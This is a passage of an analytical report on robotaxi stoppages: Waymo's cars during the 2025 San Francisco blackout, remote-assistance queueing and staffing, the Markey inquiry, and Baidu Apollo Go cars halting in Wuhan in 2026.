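Police officers also directed traffic by hand at some San Francisco junctions. Their directions suspend the all-way stop, and a car has to detect that change and retain it. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to manual traffic control. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly obstructed the officer. *Waymo Issues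 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says the recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The software most likely treated the order to stop as finished when it lost sight of the officer. A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there behind the passing van. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout, so the cars on the road that night may well have had the same weakness. Neither Waymo nor the city has named it as a cause of the stoppages.

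### 20 December, hour by hour

Most of the timeline comes from Waymo's January filing and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA submitted on 13 February for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

The first traffic signals went dark at about noon. The main power failure began at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and affected as many as 130,000 customers at its peak. Over the next few hours, Waymo's cars crossed dark intersections and carried passengers without problems that the company considered notable.

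City records show that dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. The first crew arrived two minutes later and found a Waymo blocking traffic. The firefighters had to take time to move it so that other units could get in. This was more than two hours before the company's remote staff fell behind. SFMTA does not say why the car stopped, so the stop may have been unrelated to a dark signal.

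At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some of its electric cars to its depots because its own facilities had lost power, and presumably charging capacity as well. Passenger service continued elsewhere.

The night's main failure began at about 5 p.m., when confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. The sun had set a few minutes earlier, and darkness in the unlit streets may have made signals harder for the cars to interpret, though Waymo does not list this among the causes. Early reports also suggested the cars might have lost their connection, since the power cut had knocked out mobile networks too, as Axios noted. Waymo later blamed the backlog of requests.

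Two of the three incidents the fire department recorded began within the next hour. Dispatchers sent an ambulance to Natoma and 7th streets at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called the company's first responder hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to remove the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The city has not published what happened to the patient.

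At 5:32 p.m., firefighters set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue and Saint Louis Alley, in Chinatown. The city sent robotaxi companies an "avoid the area" message in the same minute and another at 5:37. The first engine arrived at 5:36, but a Waymo blocked a later unit. At 5:43 dispatchers asked Waymo to remove a car that was completely blocking Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold.

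Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park its cars or bring them back. At a city hearing in March 2026, its managers gave two reasons for not stopping sooner. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo wanted passengers already on board to reach their destinations. The company had also been working with estimates from the power company, PG&E, that proved too optimistic about when power would return.

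Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Cars without passengers still had to find parking or drive to a depot, possibly through more dark junctions, and Waymo brought them back in waves. The city received more reports of robotaxi trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. than at any other time. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), one resident counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his flat, and his driver to the airport had to swerve between them. CarScoops reports that another resident told CNBC he had seen at least three Waymos stalled between 6 p.m. and nearly 10 p.m. Some of the evening's reports may have concerned cars that had stopped earlier, since people often wait before reporting an obstruction. Even so, Waymo probably needed to start withdrawing its cars well before 5 p.m. to have most of them off the streets by the worst of the evening.

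Waymo resumed service on Sunday evening, except in areas still without power. The city's count covers only Saturday, though robotaxis also stopped on the following days as the outages continued.

### What the stoppage figures count

Waymo has published four figures about the blackout, and people often misread them.

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the time, according to Axios, so most of the local fleet passed through the blackout. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days after the blackout, Waymo stated that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday. That is an average of eight or nine for each of the 829 cars.

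The third figure, 1,593, is the number of stoppage events in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. California's reporting rules define a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. One car can have several, but people often misread the figure as a number of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority made this mistake in its summary of the March hearing, which refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". Only 829 cars were in the area. They averaged nearly two stops each, though some may have had none and others many more.

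More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the others, 63 at most, a person drove or towed the car away. SFMTA rounded this up to "as many as 64". Waymo's count included cars that had parked out of the way of traffic, so not all of the retrieved cars had been blocking a road.

The 96% figure is easy to overrate because it leaves out how long the cars stood still. A car that held up a junction for 50 minutes and then drove off counts the same as one that waited for two minutes and ten seconds. At the March hearing, Waymo's managers declined to say how long the company's cars had obstructed traffic. The city assumed that the long stops shown in news reports and videos involved cars that had to be retrieved manually, but some of the cars that eventually drove away may have stood just as long.

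Dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 dark signals gives 23%, which is not a valid failure rate for Waymo's cars, mainly because many of the stops may have had nothing to do with a dark signal. Waymo's count includes cars that waited behind another stationary vehicle, got stuck at a congested merge or stopped because of another driver's erratic behaviour. The company also argues that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop.

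The 7,000 figure is also unsuitable as the denominator of a failure rate, because it counts successful crossings rather than attempts. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed could be counted as both a stoppage and a success. The two figures may also cover different areas and hours, since Waymo gave the number of crossings for all of Saturday.

Unrelated stops make the 23% too high, but the 120-second threshold leaves out shorter delays, and a car that stands at the front of a queue for 90 seconds can do a fair amount of harm in gridlock. To calculate the rate properly, Waymo would have to count how often its cars approached a dark signal and how many of those approaches led to a long stop because of the signal. An hourly breakdown would be even more useful, because a rate for the whole day mixes a fairly calm afternoon with the evening in which the system broke down.

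### The effects on the city

San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, counted 42 separate reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the Saturday of the blackout, compared with six the Saturday before. It merged repeated calls about the same event and left out complaints that gave no location. About a quarter of the reports mentioned more than one robotaxi, and a fifth mentioned emergency services. Most came through 311, the city's number for non-urgent requests.

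In seven of the incidents, stationary Waymos blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's bus and rail service. One Muni vehicle was 41 minutes late. The traffic controllers who supervise Muni said they had heard of more cases by radio or in conversation than staff had recorded, because staff put running the service ahead of writing reports.

Waymo and the city disagree about how often first responders moved its cars. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had taken a car out of automated mode and moved it. The city documented at least four in which they had relocated a stalled robotaxi, and it believes that figure is too low. The city's count covers a period that ends an hour later, and Waymo may not hear about every car that a firefighter moves.

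Emergency crews had less time than usual to deal with robotaxis. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. on Saturday, 58% more than on an average day, as alarms went off and people got stuck in lifts. Most of that night's emergencies had nothing to do with robotaxis, and only three incidents involving them were recorded. That count does not measure severity, however, since a 40-minute delay to one ambulance could be fatal.

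The 42 reports probably miss many incidents, as the city argues, and in some of them a bystander may have mistaken a robotaxi stuck in traffic for one that had broken down. The city acknowledged that it could not cleanly separate the effects of the blackout from those of the cars. The fire department's incidents are the strongest evidence because each has a time, a place and a vehicle in the way.

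### Whether Waymo should have expected it

Waymo described the blackout as a "novel challenge" that its cars had mostly handled well. It pointed to the scale of the power cut, which led the city to ask people to stay at home. It told the regulator that its cars had recognised dark signals in the great majority of cases, and argued that the event had raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in its current proceeding.

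The city replied that large power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen, whatever a company calls them, and that the regulator should require companies to plan for them and practise with local agencies. San Francisco burned after the 1906 earthquake, and its emergency planners expect a future one to start fires and close streets that ambulances need. The city was more interested in what a larger fleet might do in a larger emergency than in assigning blame for what happened in December.

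The city has the better argument on whether the failure was foreseeable, and Waymo's own post supports it. The company wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. Waymo therefore already knew how its cars behaved at dark signals and how many cars it had added since. It could have estimated how many confirmation requests several hundred cars would send in a blackout without predicting this particular fire.

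Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, told the Associated Press that the night was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, Fortune reports. This is largely right, because Waymo kept passenger service going for almost an hour after its remote staff began to fall behind. But the software was also designed to let cars wait at a junction for as long as remote staff took to answer, so the staffing shortage led to blocked streets.

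A passenger whose Waymo had stalled defended the car's caution, telling Bloomberg in a report carried by Fortune (2025) that it was "better safe than sorry". That may well be true for the passenger, but the cars' caution hindered the ambulance crew on its way to Natoma Street.

By the March hearing, Waymo had softened its position. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, accepted full responsibility for that evening's communication failures and called the delay in contacting the city "unacceptable".

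### Tesla and Zoox that night

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted that his company's robotaxis were "unaffected" by the power cut. This is weak evidence about Tesla's software, because its cars in San Francisco had human drivers on board, as Smart Cities Dive notes. A driver could take over if the software could not handle a junction with dark signals, and nobody outside the car would notice. Having a driver also meant that a Tesla did not have to wait for an answer from a remote office, an advantage in a blackout that a driverless Tesla would not have.

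Zoox was running an invitation-only service in the city at the time, but its fleet was so small that a night without incidents would prove little about how its cars handle dark signals. The regulator had asked Waymo whether other companies had experienced similar stoppages, and Waymo did not address the question in its reply. Every fire and transit incident that the city attributed to a particular company involved a Waymo.

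### The fixes, and two later evenings and mornings of trouble

Within three days of the blackout, Waymo promised changes, and two were in place by the end of January. One is an internal alert that goes off when the cars' requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. The other lets Waymo mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

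The earlier arithmetic shows why the second change should help. On an ordinary day, a signal that looks unlit is ambiguous because the car is more likely to have missed a lit lamp than to have reached a dead signal. Once the car has data showing that power is out across the district, the same image is nearly conclusive evidence of a dead signal, so the car has much less reason to ask a person.

The marking has to be accurate because power rarely fails or returns everywhere at once. A few signals inside a marked region will still be working, and more will come back on as engineers restore power street by street. At those junctions, the marking raises the risk that a car will dangerously mistake a hidden red light for a dead one. Waymo therefore has to keep the boundary up to date, and the estimates it relied on in December were wrong.

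The alert has a narrower benefit. Requests surged at about 5 p.m. and Waymo suspended service 55 minutes later, so a prompt alert could have brought the suspension forward by most of an hour. It would not have helped the firefighters at the substation at 2:20 p.m. Neither change does much for a car that can handle the signal but is stuck in a junction full of other vehicles.

The July 2026 trouble in San Francisco was of this last kind. After the fireworks on 4 July, heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park, stranded dozens of Waymos, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Marking a blackout could not have prevented this, because the cause was a crowd leaving at the same time, on a predictable date.

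Waymo acted sooner in the storm of 18 November 2026 than it had in the blackout, but the storm was forecast and the substation fire was not. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, but the company had withdrawn some cars before the streets became impassable.

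Neither event tested the regional marking, because that would take a large power cut. The next such outage in San Francisco will probably involve more autonomous cars than the last.

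## Remote assistance when every car asks at once

During the San Francisco blackout, hundreds of Waymos relied on answers from a small remote staff. Little was publicly known about such staff until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about them. The replies, from Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and three others, omit some of the most useful numbers but describe the work fairly well.

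### From a doubt to an answer

Suppose a Waymo reaches roadworks where oddly placed cones could be closing either of two lanes. The car sends a request, and software matches it with a free agent certified for that type of question. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which uses a similar example, explains that the agent gets live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

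Often the agent only has to answer a question, such as which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the agent can suggest a particular lane or draw a path for the car. The ADS checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, waits or refuses. In an example Waymo gave Markey, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the car proceeds, the agent returns to the pool to wait for another car's request.

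In its reply to Markey, Waymo said the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". It also said that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an answer arrives, and that they sometimes send a request as an extra check when they could confidently proceed alone.

A slow reply from a remote agent is more of a concern at a dark traffic signal, where the car stays put until the agent answers. At roadworks it may not matter, because the car may have worked out how to get past the cones by then.

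The car can reject a remote agent's advice to take a path that would hit a cyclist, because it detects the cyclist itself. It is less able to check an answer about something it was unsure of. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

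### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, or teleoperation, a person at a distance steers, brakes and accelerates while watching video from the car. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff cannot do this. Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, take control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

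The difference matters when a car blocks an ambulance. In Austin, Waymo's remote staff had to leave the driving to a police officer, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* points out. Tesla justifies its remote control by saying that its staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field crew.

Remote driving, however, depends much more on the connection. Research cited in Markey's report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. At Tesla's maximum speed for remote driving, the car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. An intruder could also use remote control to take over a vehicle, and Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, cites this risk as a reason for leaving out remote control.

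Some critics doubt that advice and driving can be so easily separated. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that supplying even one input can make someone a driver. On this view, a Waymo might count as a Level 2 car, which needs human supervision, while it seeks help for a few tens of seconds. The newsletter Changing Lanes considers the work closer to air traffic control because the staff offer guidance and the car decides whether to accept it.

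The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, instead classifies a car by what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is a Level 4 car. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith says it is arguably better labelled Level 3, at which a person must be ready to take over. This is the most useful test for an emergency because a stopped car can block a fire engine regardless of the remote worker's job title. Many of the cars that stopped at dark junctions in December would do badly on this test.

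### Who answers, and from where

Waymo told Markey that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time. After the March hearing in San Francisco, The Voice of San Francisco described "a cadre of about 70 remote assistants", which readers could take to mean the whole workforce. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes roughly 300 people working 40 hours a week.

About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The 70 include the Event Response Team, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). This senior group, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing. Fewer than 70 people may therefore be free to answer routine questions.

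Waymo had about 3,000 cars at the time, or 43 for every agent on duty. It treats its own ratio of agents to cars as confidential and would not give it to Markey. According to the SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo also declined at the March hearing to give a ratio or say when it would add capacity. The figure of 43 is out of date because the fleet has grown by about a third since then.

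The table combines the companies' letters with the follow-up answers in Markey's report. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and agent.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way latency | Can staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |
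| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | No |

Markey objected most strongly to Waymo's use of overseas staff, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that these staff learn local American road rules and must speak good English and have a clean driving record. All its agents recertify every six months, and any agent who makes a mistake loses certification until retrained. The objection has some merit for questions about traffic law, such as when to stop for a school bus. But it is unclear whether the agent in the school bus case was overseas or held an American licence.

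Markey's report probably puts too much emphasis on latency. An extra tenth of a second hardly affects a car that is stopped at a junction, whereas a queue for an agent can add minutes. The report's first finding, that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars ask for help, is more directly relevant to emergencies. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how many staff are enough. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill with reporting requirements.

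### Why a shared pool usually works

Whether a group of agents can keep up depends on three quantities. The arrival rate is the number of requests that come in each minute. The handling time is how long an agent spends on one request. Capacity is the number of requests that all the agents together can finish in a minute, which is the number of agents divided by the handling time in minutes. The average number of busy agents is

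arrival rate × handling time

as long as this is below the number on duty. Above that, requests arrive faster than the agents can finish them, and a queue builds up.

Sharing agents between cities saves a lot of staff when requests are independent, because a busy spell in one city usually coincides with a quiet one in another. In that case, the number of busy agents typically varies around its average by about the square root of that average. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten cities keeps four agents busy on average. The typical variation is two, so a company that staffs for the average plus three times the variation needs ten agents in each city, or 100 in all. If the cities share a single pool, the average is 40 and the typical variation is about six, so the company needs only 59 agents by the same rule.

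Waymo tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to decide how many agents it needs. This is sensible on an ordinary day, when requests have separate causes and cities can share a smaller pool of agents. During a blackout, every car in half a city has the same reason to request help, and a quiet evening in another city, such as Phoenix, frees only a few agents to respond.

Better software can make surges in requests for help harder to handle. Waymo told Markey that its cars need less help per mile as they improve, and that it expects staffing to change accordingly. If the company sizes its pool of agents for ordinary days, each improvement leaves fewer agents per car when all the cars need help at once.

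### A worked example

Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout, each reaches a dark signal every 3 minutes, and 70 agents are on duty. These inputs are invented, though the numbers of cars and agents are close to Waymo's. Together, the cars would reach about 267 dark signals a minute.

If 10% of crossings prompt a request and each request takes 30 seconds, about 27 requests arrive per minute, so 13 agents are busy and the other 57 are idle.

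Suppose that after dark, in heavier traffic, 40% of crossings prompt a request and each request takes an agent 60 seconds. About 107 requests arrive per minute, but the 70 agents can finish only 70. If requests kept arriving at that rate, the queue would grow by 37 every minute.

In practice the queue levels off, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't reach another signal and so asks nothing new. A moving car drives for 7.5 minutes on average between requests (3 minutes divided by 0.4). It then stands still for R minutes, which covers both the wait for an agent and the minute of handling. Each car therefore makes one request every 7.5 + R minutes, and the whole fleet makes 800 / (7.5 + R) requests a minute. The system settles when this equals the 70 that the agents can finish:

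800 = 70 × (7.5 + R)

R is then about 3.9 minutes. At any moment, about 275 cars are stopped and the other 525 are moving. Of the stopped cars, 70 are with an agent and 205 are in the queue.

Under these conditions, 70 agents can keep at most 525 cars moving, however many the company owns, and each car beyond that adds one to the number stopped. A fleet of 1,600 would have 1,075 stopped cars, almost four times as many as a fleet of 800. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

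The blackout itself had far fewer crossings than this. Waymo reported 7,000 for the whole Saturday, which the cars in the example would make in less than half an hour. Even if half of the 7,000 had happened in a single hour and each had prompted a one-minute question, only about 58 agents would have been busy. Waymo still had a backlog, so something else must have limited its capacity. Perhaps far fewer than 70 agents were available for questions about dark signals, or each answer took much longer than a minute, or cars stuck in traffic were sending other kinds of requests. Waymo has not published the figures needed to determine the cause.

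### What the model leaves out

Agents also serve other cities. At 5 p.m. in San Francisco it was 7 p.m. in Austin and 8 p.m. in Atlanta, on a Saturday five days before Christmas, and robotaxis there were presumably busy. Certification further limits which agents can help, because an agent who can check whether a passenger has left a car dirty may not be certified to advise one at a junction.

Agents also take longer to handle each request in an emergency. They need more time to judge a crowded junction at night than an empty one in daylight, and poor video slows them further. In LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, a Waymo spokesperson attributed some of the delayed confirmations partly to the outage's effect on "local connectivity".

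Delay can also create more work. After an agent tells a car to go, another Waymo may be in its way, or the traffic may have changed so much that the car rejects the advice and sends another request. If one answer in five were wasted like this, the 70 agents in the example would give only 56 useful answers a minute, and the number of stopped cars would rise from 275 to 380. Smith suspects a similar problem in the wider industry. He has observed poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests, and warns that they can cause "spiraling delays" worse than the staff shortage alone would produce.

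In the model, the order in which agents answer doesn't change the number of stopped cars, because every car is independent. The order does matter on a real street, where robotaxis block one another.

### Shortening the queue

The obvious remedy is more staff. In the example, about 94 agents could keep up, and each car would stop for only about a minute. San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood told the March hearing that Waymo needed to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

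Reserve staff have to be trained in advance, since Motional's course for new agents takes about 60 days. Calling in off-duty certified agents would be quicker, but in December Waymo suspended its service less than an hour after requests surged. Tired or hurried agents also make mistakes, and a wrong answer at a dark junction could send a car into cross traffic. A larger pool is still probably worth the money, though it has to scale with the fleet. Cummings and Koopman both want extra permit conditions for companies with more than a certain number of cars, and SFMTA asked the state to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow.

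Companies can also reduce the number of cars in service. Zoox told Markey that it tracks its remote staff's workload and makes fewer robotaxis available when that workload is high. In the example, withdrawing 200 of the 800 cars would cut the number stopped from 275 to 75. But withdrawn cars have to return to their depots, possibly through the same dark junctions, so this works much better before the queue forms than after.

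Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, needs no extra staff. A car with an ambulance behind it should be answered before one that is holding up nobody, and the front car in a jam before those behind it. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a "triage-type" system for operational issues, but it is unclear whether this covers the order in which agents answer cars. The company also has to know which cars are most urgent, and on 20 December the city dispatchers who knew struggled to get through. They called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Triage also makes low-ranked cars wait longer, and a car left on a quiet side street may be on an ambulance's route ten minutes later.

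Agents could save more time by answering for several cars at once. After confirming that a junction is dark, an agent might clear every Waymo that approaches it in the next few minutes. If each answer served three cars, the second case in the example would need about 36 agents instead of 107. But one mistake would then affect all of those cars. If the power came back after two minutes, several of them might keep treating a red light as a dead signal.

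Waymo marks blacked-out regions so that its cars will request help less often and, in its words, cross dark junctions "more decisively". When the agents are overloaded, even a small reduction in requests greatly reduces the number of stopped cars. If the share of crossings that prompt a request fell from 40% to 30%, the number of stopped cars in the example would drop from 275 to about 100. At 20%, it would be about 50.

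But a car that asks less may make more mistakes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes a choice between playing it safe, which may obstruct traffic, and going through the dark light so that others can move. The loss of safety depends on how often an agent stops a car from doing something wrong. If, again with invented figures, this happens once in 1,000 requests, a fleet that dropped 1,400 requests in a day would make one or two bad crossings that an agent would have prevented. Those crossings could cause a serious collision. If agents almost never change the car's plan, the requests mostly cause delay and the company should drop them. Markey asked the companies how often remote advice changes a car's plan, and none gave a figure.

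More capable software would ease the trade-off by letting cars ask for help less often without guessing more. Motional's experience offers some evidence of this. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and steering round things. These are shares of the total, so they do not show how far the total fell. City-wide blackouts, unlike stationary obstacles, are too rare to practise on. Koopman told Axios that people can "muddle through a novel situation with high uncertainty", and he thinks machine learning is at its worst in such situations.

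A cheaper improvement would be to change where the car waits. Waymo told Markey that a car which cannot keep a stable connection to its agents looks for a safe place to pull over. A car that has waited a minute for an answer at a junction with no working signals could do the same where there is room. It would still be waiting for an agent, but an ambulance could get past.

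## Stopping in the road when the connection or the central system fails

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, probably because they had lost contact with the company's central computers. Extra remote staff are little help to a car that has lost its link, unlike one that is still connected and waiting for an overloaded remote agent. What happens to a disconnected car depends on how much it can do alone and where its designers have it stop.

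### What the car needs from outside

The perception, prediction and planning software runs on computers inside the car, which also hold a copy of the map. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres every second, so it can't wait for a distant server before it brakes. In principle, a robotaxi with no connection can stay in its lane, stop at red lights and finish a trip it has started.

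The company's servers assign trips, send map updates and notices of closed streets, and carry remote advice and passengers' calls for help. A map from that morning is nearly always good enough, but in an emergency a list of closed streets can go out of date within minutes. A disconnected car may therefore drive well in ordinary traffic but still head for a fire scene that the company would have kept it away from.

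A car exchanges short messages with the servers at regular intervals, and it usually treats the connection as lost when several in a row fail to arrive. A failed mobile mast and a crashed server both stop these messages, so the car may not be able to tell which has failed. The difference matters to the city because a mast serves a few streets, while a server may support the whole local fleet.

Engineers also have to decide how long a car may keep driving without a connection before it stops. Suppose each car loses its signal for more than five seconds ten times a day, in tunnels and between tall buildings. If the cars stopped after five seconds, a fleet of 1,000 would make 10,000 needless stops a day. A two-minute limit would prevent nearly all of them, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour could then travel 1.7 kilometres while nobody could contact it.

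A second mobile network reduces the risk, but a power cut or a large crowd can disable both networks at once, and both lead to the same company servers. The benefit is therefore smaller than it would be if the networks failed independently. In that case, two networks that were each down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, would be down together for only about half a minute a year.

### Four ways to end a trip

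The best response to a lost connection is usually to finish the trip. This requires all the car's normal sensing and planning, plus a route stored on board. The car drops the passenger off at their destination, then parks instead of looking for another fare. But by continuing, the car may drive into the emergency that cut the connection.

The next best choice is to drive to a safe place nearby, such as a car park or a quiet side street. The car needs a stored list of such places, the ability to plan a route to one without a server, and enough working sensors to drive for several more minutes. If a hundred cars drive to the same car park, the later ones will need somewhere else to go.

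Pulling over to the kerb or shoulder takes less driving but is still difficult. The car has to detect traffic beside and behind it, predict whether other drivers will let it in, and find a space that isn't a bus stop or fire station exit. A car in the middle lane of an urban expressway also has to cross at least one lane of fast traffic.

Stopping in the lane is the simplest option for the car, which needs only brakes, enough steering to stay between the lines and some view of the road ahead. It may be the only choice left after a serious sensor or computer failure. Braking gently from 80 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds and 120 metres, which gives drivers behind some warning, but the stopped car remains a danger for as long as it stays in the lane.

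A car that loses its connection but has no other fault still has working cameras, lidar and brakes, so it should normally have the first three choices available. If it stops in its lane anyway, it is probably following a rule that its designers wrote.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic police, transport officials and company staff went to the cars. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars stuck at junctions, on elevated highways and in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides.

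The usual figure of 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer. Reuters reported that the officer said at least 100 were affected, in a video published by the Shanghai outlet The Paper. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, gives a range of 80 to 100. The official police statement mentioned only "multiple" or "numerous" cars. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so roughly a tenth of the fleet stopped, though many of the others may have been parked at the time.

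*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He told Wang that the journey, which should have taken about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his repeated calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could have opened the doors, but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

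Some passengers reached support staff more easily than others. One, quoted in 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), said the car moved jerkily from the start, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a driving system fault, an instruction to stay belted in and a message that staff would arrive within about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten. The passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out with the agent's permission. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the call disconnected each time, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). That passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

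Police reported no injuries and said passengers had left the cars safely. Videos showed some of the stopped cars being hit from behind, and 凤凰网's July article reports several rear-end collisions. A driver travelling at 80 kilometres an hour who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 75 metres to stop, and another vehicle may hide the stationary taxi until it is closer than that.

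### The search for a cause

The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding, which could mean a software bug, a broken server or many other faults, and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the results would appear in a public notice. 金融科技日报 reports that by early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs. No official finding on the cause appears to be public.

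Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together suggested that communication with the central system had failed, rather than the driving software. TechNode (2026) reported that analysts thought a cloud communication fault or a weakness in the algorithms might have triggered a "safe stop". By July, 凤凰网 was describing the loss of the cloud link as the established cause, without citing an official finding or a statement from Baidu.

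The cloud explanation is still the most likely. It fits the timing, the customer service agents' mentions of a network fault and the number of cars that stopped, which individual sensor failures could not explain. But a complete failure of the central system should have stopped nearly every car on the road, and differences between the passengers' accounts suggest a partial fault. It may have affected one group of servers or one mobile network, or corrupted a message that only some cars received.

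Lu also said that his car left the main carriageway after the SOS system finally responded, so its motors and steering worked and it had somewhere to go. Perhaps the connection had returned, or a remote worker moved the car. Either way, it had probably been waiting for permission or guidance. The Next Web states that the cars activated no emergency protocol, but it also describes their hazard lights blinking, as one would expect in a programmed stop.

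Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April, and China later stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). In early August, cars began taking passengers again in three districts, mostly on simpler suburban roads. In Caidian, one of the three, some users could order a car but waited a long time without getting one. A stopped car does less harm on a quieter road, so the limited restart is weak evidence that Baidu has fixed the fault. On 18 August the company updated its terms of use, which list network failures, lost communications and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they book.

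### North Beach, August 2023

Cruise's cars caused a smaller jam in San Francisco's North Beach district on Friday 11 August 2023, the day after state regulators let the company expand. Shortly after 11 p.m., as many as ten of them stopped around Vallejo Street and Grant Avenue, according to Jalopnik's *Ten Cruise Robotaxis Block Traffic Just Days After Expanding Operations*. They blocked two narrow streets for about 15 minutes.

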